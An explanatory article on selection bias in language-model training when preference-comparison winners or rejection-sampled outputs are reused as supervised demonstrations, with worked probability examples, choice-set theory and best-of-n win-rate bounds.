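# Selection bias when preferred model outputs are reused as demonstrations

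## How preferred outputs become training examples

Selection bias is a systematic error that arises when something other than chance determines which cases an observer sees. It can arise in a common step of language model training, in which a developer has a model write several answers to the same prompt, asks a judge which is best, and trains a model to imitate that answer as if an expert had written it. The answer enters the training data because the judge preferred it to a particular set of alternatives, which usually came from the same model or a closely related one.

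The generator is the model that writes the candidate outputs, and the student is the model being trained. They are often different models but can be the same one. The judge is the person or model that picks the better output. In each comparison, the preferred output is the winner and the other is the loser. Many datasets label them "chosen" and "rejected".

### Demonstrations, comparisons and scores

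A demonstration is an example of desired behaviour for the student to imitate, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training on such examples. The student, written π, gives each token (a word or part of a word) of a demonstration y some probability, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss

−log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which amounts to raising the probability of the whole text. The formula has no term for who wrote y, what y was better than, or by how much. A developer can therefore put a winner where a human-written answer used to stand without changing a line of the training code.

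Early practice, at least as described, kept demonstrations separate from preference rankings. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method behind InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. OpenAI used demonstrations written by its labellers for SFT, and used the labellers' rankings of model outputs to train a scoring model.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, every output has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

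P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap between the two rewards enters the formula.

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the estimate of r. It learns from comparisons by minimising −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). After training, it can score one output on its own, which makes it a cheap substitute for a human judge.

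Developers use such scores in several ways. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further: the student generates outputs during training, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the student towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves with the loss

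−log σ(β log [π(winner | x) / π₀(winner | x)] − β log [π(loser | x) / π₀(loser | x)]).

Here π₀ is a frozen reference model, normally the student before this stage, and β sets how closely the student stays to it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens DPO to supervised learning, and the mechanics are similar. But DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, while SFT on winners discards the loser.

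### Training on the winners of a preference dataset

In the most direct method, the developer takes an existing dataset of comparisons, removes the rejected outputs, and runs SFT on the preferred ones.

A widely used dataset of this kind is Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses, from one model or from two different ones, and picked the one that would continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. They also rated how strong each preference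 was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

The data came in three tranches. The first has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, all on outputs of a model trained to act as if it had a prompt describing a helpful assistant. The second has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. A preference model trained on the first tranche had already selected the outputs in the second by best-of-n sampling, most often with n = 16, before any person saw them. The third has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons on outputs of RLHF models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

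The crowdworkers who compared the responses were fallible judges. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor. The crowdworkers were told to reward honesty but not expected to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links.

The red-teaming half poses a separate problem for anyone who wants demonstrations. Bai and colleagues chose its format to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, and they note that it is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". They advise others who want harmless dialogue models to have users pick the response that moves the conversation in the better direction. They were writing about RLHF, but the difficulty seems at least as great for SFT. Each response the crowdworker picked became part of the conversation, so even the less harmful response in a later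 pair replies to a conversation that earlier picks had pushed towards harm. Before training on either response, a developer also has to establish whether the label marks the more harmful or the less harmful one.

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on preferred responses alone because DPO needs a reference model, and no suitable one was available for HH-RLHF, whose outputs came from a model they did not have. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and called the result Preferred-FT. They also tested it as a method in its own right, and it did not do well. On a summarisation task, further training on preferred summaries did not significantly improve a model already fine-tuned on human-written ones, while DPO reached a win rate of about 61% against the reference summaries and PPO reached 57%. In dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method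 that beat the preferred responses in the test set. The best of 128 samples from Preferred-FT roughly matched DPO, so Preferred-FT could produce better answers but did not typically do so. The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters and give little indication of how large the gap would be at today's sizes.

The dataset has stayed in use longer than the models that generated it. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses it in its experiments, with a much newer student model, Qwen3-8B-Base.

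### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, the developer generates new candidates from which to select training examples. The name comes from computational statistics, where it means sampling from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discarding some samples so that the rest follow a harder one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes four steps for language models: choose prompts and a reward model, generate several completions per prompt, rank them by reward, and run SFT on the top ones. Best-of-n uses the same first three steps but gives the selected output to a user without changing the model.

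The developer can rank completions within each prompt and keep the best one, or rank the whole pool and keep the best overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four completions each, taking the top five overall keeps two completions for one prompt and none for another. The ranking rule therefore affects which prompts the student is trained on as well as which answers. Lambert also says that the method is very widely used but poorly documented, with no standard implementation.

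Meta's reports on its Llama models are among the fuller accounts of this process. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the developers sampled K outputs per prompt from the most recent chat model, scored them with their best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one, which the report calls "the new gold standard". The model's best-scoring output thus takes the role of an expert's answer. The reward model was trained on human comparisons between responses, including more than 1.4 million that Meta collected itself. In 35% of the safety comparisons, the preferred response was unsafe because both responses were.

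Meta trained five successive versions this way. It used rejection sampling alone up to the fourth version, then ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and the smaller models learned from its selected outputs. At first, each version learned only from its immediate predecessor's samples. After some skills regressed, Meta widened the pool to include the best samples from all earlier versions.

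*Llama 2* also shows why drawing more candidates is attractive. As n grows, the highest reward among the samples keeps rising while the median stays the same. *Llama 2* treats the gap between them as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best output, though this gain is measured in reward-model score. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied, can raise the maximum further. For the later models, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 outputs.

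*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives figures for the procedure. For each prompt from its human annotation work, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 outputs, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round or the best one for a particular skill, and kept the output with the highest reward. In later rounds, it used system prompts to steer the tone and format of the candidates. Meta then ran SFT on the selected outputs, other synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated material, followed by DPO. It ran this cycle six times, and by the end most of the training data was model-written.

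In the Llama 3 comparisons, the response that annotators preferred could often still be improved. After choosing the better of two responses, they could edit it or prompt the model to revise it, so some prompts have three ranked responses, with the edited one on top.

### Training on outputs with a high absolute rating

A judge can also grade each output on a fixed scale, and the developer can keep only those that receive the top grade. OpenAI did this with a method called FeedME. The 2022 announcement explained InstructGPT in terms of RLHF, but a footnote added that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method". Many outside researchers missed this and thought that text-davinci-002, one of the deployed models, had been trained with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected the error. OpenAI then described FeedME as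 SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7, a description recorded in the post's comments.

The same loss was therefore applied to text written by people and text sampled from models. The discussion under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* also quotes Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's announcement, as saying that the model samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. OpenAI did not say how those earlier models were trained or how many samples received the top grade.

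When all the outputs for a prompt are poor, a comparison still produces a winner, but a fixed threshold of 7 excludes the prompt entirely. This can remove too many difficult prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this problem with a similar filter. An earlier Llama model gave code samples one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta at first kept only samples with both points. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. To correct this, Meta revised answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

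### Practice in 2026

Developers still use the step that FeedME and the two Llama recipes share, though those recipes are now history. The most visible change is in how outputs are selected. When a task has a checkable answer, developers often use a test. Meta was already moving toward this with Llama 3. Its smaller models improved when trained on a larger model's code, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output did not help and could even hurt, so the developers added parsers and unit tests to filter the solutions.

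*Marathoner* (September 2026), a report on agents for very long tasks, used unit tests to select training examples. Kimi K3 attempted 50,000 synthetic tasks and another 3,000 that chained several tasks together. An attempt counted as successful only if it passed every unit test. The developers kept 40,820 successful attempts, spread fairly evenly over three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw), and fine-tuned a different, much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on them for five epochs.

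*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026), a report on a vision-language model for physical tasks, describes the same step between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote four candidate chains of reasoning per query. A filter that included a check of the final answer left about a million examples. The developers then trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these examples and used the resulting model to start the second stage.

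Both reports call their method rejection sampling, but they apply a pass mark, which makes the method closer to FeedME than to Llama 2's best-of-K rule. If all four candidates fail the check, none goes into the training set. Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a poem, have no unit test, so a person or a model still judges the outputs by preference.

### Why developers do it

Good demonstrations are expensive. Rafailov and colleagues observe that people's judgments of relative quality are often easier to collect than expert answers. Meta stopped commissioning handwritten SFT data for Llama 2 after 27,540 examples. Its researchers had compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the fine-tuned model and found that the samples were often just as good, so they shifted annotation effort towards preference comparisons. For code, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* argues that synthetic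 data costs less than intensive annotation, comes in larger quantities and does not depend on the annotators' expertise.

Rejection sampling also lets developers avoid reinforcement learning, or at least do less of it. RLHF with PPO keeps several models running and generates text inside the training loop, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable. They tried a publicly available PPO model for the HH-RLHF dialogue task and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base model. Rejection sampling has two simple steps, generating and scoring a batch of text and then running ordinary SFT on a fixed file. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* gives a similar reason, reporting that reinforcement learning sharpened the model's reasoning but that scaling it up this way took a lot of resources.

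The boundary between fine-tuning on preferred outputs and reinforcement learning is not sharp. *Llama 2* classes rejection sampling as a reinforcement learning algorithm. Rejection sampling draws many outputs per prompt from a fixed model, while PPO draws one output per prompt from a model that changes at every step. The two become more similar when rejection sampling is repeated over several rounds. Most of these developers also followed SFT on preferred outputs with PPO, DPO or more reinforcement learning.

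### A running example

To calculate the effect of this step, suppose that for one prompt a generator gives a good answer with probability 0.1, a middling one with probability 0.5 and a bad one with probability 0.4. A judge compares two independently drawn answers and always prefers the one with the better grade. If the grades are the same, each answer is equally likely to win. An expert's answer would be better than all three, but the generator never produces it.

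The judge in this example makes no mistakes, so any shortfall comes from the range of answers the generator produces and from the comparison itself. A developer who fine-tunes on the winning answer uses it in place of an expert's answer, although the winner is good in only 19% of comparisons.

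## The difference between winning a comparison and giving a demonstration

Developers seldom spell out why a winner can stand in for an expert's answer. The reasoning seems to rest on three premises:

1. The winner is better than the loser.
2. An output that beats the loser is good enough to imitate.
3. Imitating that output moves the student toward what people want.

For the winner to be better than the loser, the two outputs must differ in quality and the judge must notice. The crowdworkers who chose the winners in HH-RLHF often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers, so a fair number of those winners may not be better by the developers' standards. Even a perfect judge can't pick a better output when the two are equally good. In the running example, the two answers have the same grade in 42% of comparisons, and the judge's choice between them is arbitrary.

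An output can win a comparison and still be too poor to imitate if the loser was also poor, and the comparison does not record how good the loser was. In the running example, 16% of the winners are bad because both answers were bad. Llama 2's unsafe winners also came from pairs in which both answers were unsafe. A developer can check whether winners are good enough to imitate only by grading them individually rather than against the loser.

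Imitating winners improves a student only if the student starts out worse than the winners, since a student that already outperforms the generator would get worse. The generator's outputs must also differ in how much judges like them. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) quantifies this second condition using average preference, the probability that an output beats a random output of the generator on the same prompt. If the generator writes both outputs in every pair and the student learns to reproduce the winners perfectly, the student's win rate against the generator is 0.5 plus twice the variance of average preference among the generator's outputs. If judges like all the outputs equally, the student gains nothing. Any gain is measured by the judge's standard, which may differ from what people want.

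The argument is probably weakest in the step from the first premise to the second, which turns a fact about two outputs into a recommendation to prefer one of them to everything else the student could write. Research on how robots learn from people includes a precise account of what goes wrong in this step.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, the choice set. The person tends to pick options with a higher reward but sometimes slips. If r is the person's reward function and C the choice set, the person picks option c with probability

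P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The noise parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. (The full version also has a "grounding function", which translates feedback such as a spoken instruction into behaviour that the reward function can score. Comparisons and demonstrations need no translation.)

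A learner, meaning any system that tries to infer r, observes the choice and shifts its belief toward reward functions that made the choice likely. To do this, it has to know what else the person could have chosen. For example, someone who switches a robot off could instead have let it run. The choice set in a comparison is the two outputs shown, while in a demonstration it is everything the person could have done. An expert who writes an answer has implicitly rejected every other answer they could have written.

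Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, and both paths end at the goal, the learner can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug but learns nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the learner can also rule out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have stopped somewhere else but did not.

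A demonstration therefore carries more information than a comparison, and treating a comparison as a demonstration assumes the judge made decisions they never made. The reverse conversion is much safer. An expert's answer that is better than all alternatives is also better than any particular one, so a developer can pair it with a model output and call it the winner. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SPIN that does roughly this. It trains the student to favour demonstrations over its own samples, with a loss much like DPO's. The conversion discards some of what the demonstration implies, but it adds nothing false as long as the expert's answer really is better.

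In an intermediate case, a person takes the robot's path and hands back an improved one. An earlier robotics method treated the improved path as a demonstration, though it took only a single step toward it. Jeon and colleagues point out that the correction can equally be read as a comparison between the two paths. The Llama 3 annotators who edited the better of two responses gave this kind of feedback.

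Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. An expert's response and a preference label are both human choices, but the denominator of the label's probability includes only the two responses in the pair, while the denominator of the demonstration's probability sums over every possible response. They list as a limitation that the second calculation assumes complete knowledge of the possible responses. A developer can still learn from both kinds of data. Jeon and colleagues combine them by multiplying the probabilities, each calculated over its own choice set.

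### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares outputs a and b and prefers a. An expert could have written a third output, e, but the generator did not produce it, so the judge never saw it. The learner is considering two hypotheses about the rewards, and β = 1.

| | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of e | P(a beats b) | P(a) if a were a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
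| Hypothesis 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Output a has a reward 1 higher than b under both hypotheses, so it wins the comparison with probability 0.73 either way, and the result favours neither hypothesis. If the learner treats a as a demonstration, the reward of e enters the denominator. The probability of a is then exp(1) / [exp(1) + exp(0) + exp(3)] = 0.11 under hypothesis 1 and exp(3) / [exp(3) + exp(2) + exp(0)] = 0.71 under hypothesis 2, a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favour of hypothesis 2. A learner that started with equal probabilities for the two hypotheses would now assign 86% to e being the worst of the three outputs, although nobody has evaluated e.

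The probability of choosing a from all three outputs equals the probability of choosing either a or b from the three, multiplied by the probability of choosing a from the pair. The second probability is the real comparison, and it is 0.73 under both hypotheses. The first is the chance that a free author would write a or b and not e, which is 0.16 under hypothesis 1 and 0.96 under hypothesis 2. The ratio of those two values is the whole spurious factor. It doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, so the learner would have shifted toward hypothesis 2 by the same amount if b had won. The error also compounds, and three independent comparisons like this one would put the odds for hypothesis 2 above 200 to 1.

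How bad the error is depends on who the learner thinks was choosing. In the version that Zeng and colleagues give, each response in the denominator is weighted by its probability under some default policy. If that policy writes e 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between a and b, the spurious factor falls from 6 to 1.1. The harm comes from treating the winner as the choice of an expert who could easily have written e. (Econometricians have a related problem, where a person chose from a full set and the analyst keeps only a sample of it, and *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) restates the correction that Daniel McFadden published in 1978.)

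### When the learner assumes the wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of mistake in general. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller packet next to it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

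They classify such errors by a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option is in both the person's real choice set and the set the learner assumes, and B if it is only in the assumed set. The number describes how the sets overlap, with 1 meaning that the assumed set lies inside the real one. There is no B1, because such a set cannot contain an option the real one lacks.

The experiments used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person always demonstrated the best path in its own choice set. The learner knew how much the person valued the goal but had to infer the value of lava and of each extra step. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid, 24 in all, and computed what the learner would infer with the right set and with the wrong one.

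The two measures are entropy change and regret. Entropy change is the entropy (spread) of the correct belief minus that of the mistaken belief, so a positive value means the mistake made the learner overconfident. Regret is how much true reward the learner loses by acting on the mistaken belief instead of the correct one. It can be negative because a mistake can happen to help.

| Class | Assumed set compared with the real one | Median effect on confidence | Mean regret |
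|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller, inside it | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger, contains it | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger, contains it | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

Median regret was 0 in every class, so most mistakes did not change the learner's behaviour enough to matter. B3 had by far the worst result, a maximum regret of 24.7. Only in B3 can the person's choice be the worst option in the assumed set. In one case the person could choose between two very bad paths and took the slightly better one. The learner's assumed alternatives were all shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred lava and longer paths.

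A developer who treats winners as demonstrations does not make that particular mistake. The assumed set is everything an expert could write, which includes the two outputs the judge saw, so the error is A2 if the winner happens to be the best possible answer and B2 if a better one was missing from the pair. For open-ended prompts, B2 must be much more common. In the worked example, if hypothesis 2 is true, a is the best answer (A2) and the spurious evidence happens to favor the correct hypothesis. If hypothesis 1 is true, the best answer is e (B2) and the evidence favors the wrong hypothesis. The gridworld averages show the same pattern, with a slight benefit in A2 and a loss in B2, though the B2 figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.64 over 24 cases.

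A single missing option can be enough to mislead the learner. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so the person had to demonstrate a long path through lava. The learner assumed the person had also considered a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and its regret was 0.666.

The median results for A2 and B2 pointed to underconfidence, but the worked example produces overconfidence, partly because of how it is set up. The real comparison in the example gives no information about the two hypotheses, so the correct belief is 50/50. No belief about two hypotheses can be less certain than that, so any error has to look like overconfidence. When the real choice is informative, the correct belief is more certain than 50/50, and assuming a larger set can lead to a belief that is less certain than it should be.

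Suppose output a has reward 2 and output b has reward 0 under one hypothesis, and the rewards are swapped under the other. A win for a then favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 7.4. Now suppose the learner treats a as a demonstration, and the expert could also have written a close paraphrase of a with the same reward. Adding the paraphrase lowers the probability of a from 0.88 to 0.47 if the first hypothesis is true, but only from 0.12 to 0.11 if the second is true. The factor therefore falls to 4.4, and with nine paraphrases it falls to 1.7. Something similar may have happened in the gridworlds, where many paths were probably near-substitutes. Language has many paraphrases, and also better answers that no generator wrote, so a set of winners could make a learner overconfident about some things and underconfident about others.

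Researchers disagree about whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the choice set. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large one, since this makes the disastrous B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. They prove that if the person always picks the best available option, a learner that assumes too large a set becomes overconfident and can end up certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too small a set at worst learns nothing. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick cannot keep a cup of coffee level. If the robot assumes the person could have moved the arm in any way, it infers that they want to spill the coffee. They found the same overconfidence in simulations where the person's choices were noisy. In a study with ten participants, comparing each demonstration only with similar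 or simpler movements gave a better estimate of what people wanted.

The coffee example also applies to human-written answers. An annotator with twenty minutes and no specialist knowledge isn't choosing from every possible answer, so ordinary demonstrations already involve some of this error. But while a robot has to guess what its user could have done, a developer with a preference dataset has both outputs on file and knows the choice set unless they delete the rejected one.

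### Does SFT make this mistake?

An obvious objection is that SFT does not infer a reward. It does not represent hypotheses about e or compute a posterior over them. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to bringing the student's distribution as close as possible to the demonstrator's, as measured by the forward KL divergence. When the demonstrations are winning outputs, the student learns to imitate them, producing each output with probability proportional to its original probability times its average preference, as Zhang and Ranganath show.

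I think... the reply is right as far as it goes.

 If a developer only wants a student that beats the generator, and measures whether it does, no false belief about rewards comes into it.

The reply does not justify the premise that a winner is good enough to imitate, because the developer relied on that premise when choosing the data. It also does not remove e from the calculation, because the student's probabilities over all possible texts sum to 1, so raising some of them lowers others. If the generator never writes e, a flexible enough student trained on enough winners will give e a probability close to zero, even if e is the best answer. DPO's loss has terms only for the winner and the loser, so it does not directly push e's probability down, although that probability can still change.

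The claim that SFT infers no reward is also debatable. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT on tokens is equivalent to a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring the reward an expert is pursuing. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route and finds that SFT and DPO have the same kind of implicit reward. Both results depend on particular mathematical choices, such as how to measure the distance between student and expert. They show that one can interpret a fine-tuned model as containing a reward that explains its training data as expert behaviour, but not that the network represents such a reward internally.

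That reading is harmless until someone uses the reward, as Li and colleagues do. They score each token by how much more probable it is under the finished SFT model than under a checkpoint from halfway through training and then run reinforcement learning on those scores. This consistently outperformed plain SFT across four base models. If the demonstrations were actually outputs that had won a comparison, the same procedure would optimise the student toward a reward inferred from the wrong choice set.

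Other methods infer the reward explicitly. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, agree with the reply about SFT, which they say recovers no explicit objective. Their method, PARED, trains a small classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the student's samples using eight features, including helpfulness and length, and uses the classifier's score as a reward. With 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, SFT alone gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a 79.0% win rate over its original version, and adding PARED raised that to 85.8%.

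The PARED experiments also suggest that a score learned from one set of alternatives may work less well on another. The classifier was good at telling GPT-5.1's answers from those of a second model, GPT-OSS-20B. But when Wiliński and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, its pick beat a random one only 58% of the time, excluding ties. They think the lack of variety among the 16 answers is a likely reason. A developer who used winning outputs as demonstrations for PARED would be training the classifier to recognize what experts do from outputs that had only beaten a few alternatives. Neither of the two papers reports results for PARED or the token-scoring method in that case, so the size of the resulting error is unknown.

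## What a model learns from the winners

When one generator independently draws both candidate outputs for a prompt, a short calculation gives the exact distribution of the winners that the student learns to imitate for that prompt.

### The target distribution

Write g(y) for the probability that the generator writes output y, and a(y) for the average preference of y, its chance of beating a random output of the same generator. Output y can become the winner in two ways: the generator draws it first and it beats the second draw, or the generator draws it second and it beats the first. Each has probability g(y) × a(y), so the winners follow the distribution

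q(y) = 2 g(y) a(y).

The factor of 2 makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two independent draws from the same generator are equally likely to win, so the mean of a(y) over the generator's outputs is 0.5.

Zhang and Ranganath identify q as the target distribution of SFT on preferred outputs, because the loss is lowest when the student matches q. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) makes the same point for answers that pass an automatic check. In that case, the gradient of the SFT loss is proportional to the gradient of the forward KL divergence to the generator's distribution with the failing answers removed. In practice, a student only approximates its target, because the data are finite and training stops early.

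In the running example, a good answer beats every middling and bad one, which together make up 90% of the generator's outputs, and it beats another good answer half the time. Its average preference is therefore 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The averages for middling and bad answers are calculated the same way.

| Answer | Generator's probability | Average preference | Share of winners | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
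| Good | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Bad | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Expert's | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

The expert's answer would beat anything the generator writes, but its probability in the target is 2 × 0 × 1 = 0. More comparisons or a better judge wouldn't change this.

The last column is 2a(y), which can never exceed 2, so selecting the better of two outputs can at most double the probability of any output. A brilliant answer that the generator writes once in a million attempts turns up among the winners at most twice in a million. The multiplier for a bad answer, however, can fall to zero. Training on the winners of pairs is therefore much better at making bad answers rarer than at making excellent ones common.

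RLHF has no such limit. The standard formulation penalises KL divergence from the generator. Its optimal solution multiplies g(y) by exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the result to sum to 1. As β shrinks, the multiplier for the best outputs can grow very large. But an output with probability zero stays at zero, so this version of RLHF doesn't find the expert's answer either.

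The formula for q changes if two models write the candidates, as happened in part of HH-RLHF. The share of y among the winners is g₁(y) times y's chance of beating a random output of the second model, plus g₂(y) times y's chance of beating a random output of the first. If the first model's outputs win 80% of these comparisons, 80% of the demonstrations come from the first model. The results below assume that one model writes both candidates.

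### How much better the student gets

Suppose the student reproduces q perfectly and the same judge compares its outputs with fresh ones from the generator. An output y beats a fresh output with probability a(y), so the student's win rate is the mean of a(y) over the student's outputs:

win rate = Σ q(y) a(y) = 2 Σ g(y) a(y)².

The sum on the right is the mean of a² over the generator's outputs. The mean of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean, and the mean is 0.5, so

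win rate = 2 (Var(a) + 0.25) = 0.5 + 2 Var(a).

This proves the earlier formula, Theorem 5.1 in Zhang and Ranganath. It requires only a probability that each output beats each other output, not a hidden reward or a Bradley-Terry model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes a similar observation about estimating the win rate of best-of-n from logged comparisons.

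In the running example, the variance is

0.1 × 0.45² + 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.0675,

and the win rate is 63.5%. A developer who looked only at that figure would see a clear improvement, and it is one. But 81% of the "demonstrations" behind it were not good answers. More than half of the variance (0.036 of 0.0675) comes from the bad answers, which lose a lot of probability. The student wins more often mainly because it embarrasses itself less.

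The variance in the theorem is the variance within a prompt. If a generator always answers easy questions well and hard ones badly, the quality of its outputs varies widely across the dataset, but for any one prompt the judge chooses between outputs of nearly equal quality, so the student gains almost nothing. For a whole dataset, the expected win rate is 0.5 plus twice the within-prompt variance, averaged over prompts.

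### The ceiling for pairs

If the judge makes no mistakes and output quality varies continuously, so that no two outputs tie, an output's average preference is its percentile among the generator's outputs. For example, an output better than 70% of them has an average preference of 0.7. Average preference is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, and the win rate is 0.5 + 2/12, or two thirds.

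No judge can raise the win rate above 2/3. Suppose the judge compares each pair among three outputs drawn from the generator once. Each output's chance of beating both others is the mean of a², where a is an output's chance of beating a random opponent, because the two opponents are independent draws. At most one of the three can beat both others, so the three chances add up to no more than 1, and the mean of a² is at most 1/3. The win rate is twice that mean. This argument also covers judges who make random errors or have circular preferences, so errors cannot raise the ceiling, though they can do other damage.

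The two-thirds limit is the same for weak and strong generators. The running example falls 3.2 points short of it because answers that receive the same grade are tied. The limit applies to a single round, so a developer can exceed it by using the student as the next generator.

### Selecting from more than two

Rejection sampling usually selects from more than two candidates. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution of the best of n outputs. If F(y) is the probability that a random output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then the best of n has the distribution

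qₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

This is because all n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, but in some of those cases all n score strictly lower, so y cannot be the best. For the grades in the running example and n = 2, this gives 0.16 for bad answers, 0.9² − 0.4² = 0.65 for middling ones and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for good ones, as before. Choosing the best of n draws can multiply an output's probability by at most n, which generalises the earlier limit.

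Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n outputs has a win rate of at most n/(n+1) against a single output from the same generator. If we draw n + 1 outputs, n for best-of-n and one for the generator, each is equally likely to score highest, so the highest-scoring output is among the n candidates with probability n/(n+1). Ties bring the win rate below this. For the 10 to 30 candidates that Meta typically drew per prompt for Llama 3, the maximum is between 91% and 97%, as measured by the reward model used for selection. If its scores are noisy, the gain as judged by people is smaller.

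A student that wins more often has also moved further from the generator. The usual measure is the KL divergence from the generator, the average of log(qₙ(y)/g(y)) over the selected outputs, in units called nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers a rough intuition: best-of-n is a bit like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would put it log n nats away. The formula in the article is slightly smaller,

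log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is in general only an upper bound, although researchers often treated it as always exact. It is exact when no single output has an appreciable probability and no two outputs tie. With two equally likely outputs of different quality, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues also found that the formula clearly overstated the divergence for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at n of about 20 on prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

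The running example also has ties, so the formula overstates its divergence too.

| Candidates per prompt | Good winners | Win rate | Ceiling | True KL (nats) | KL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
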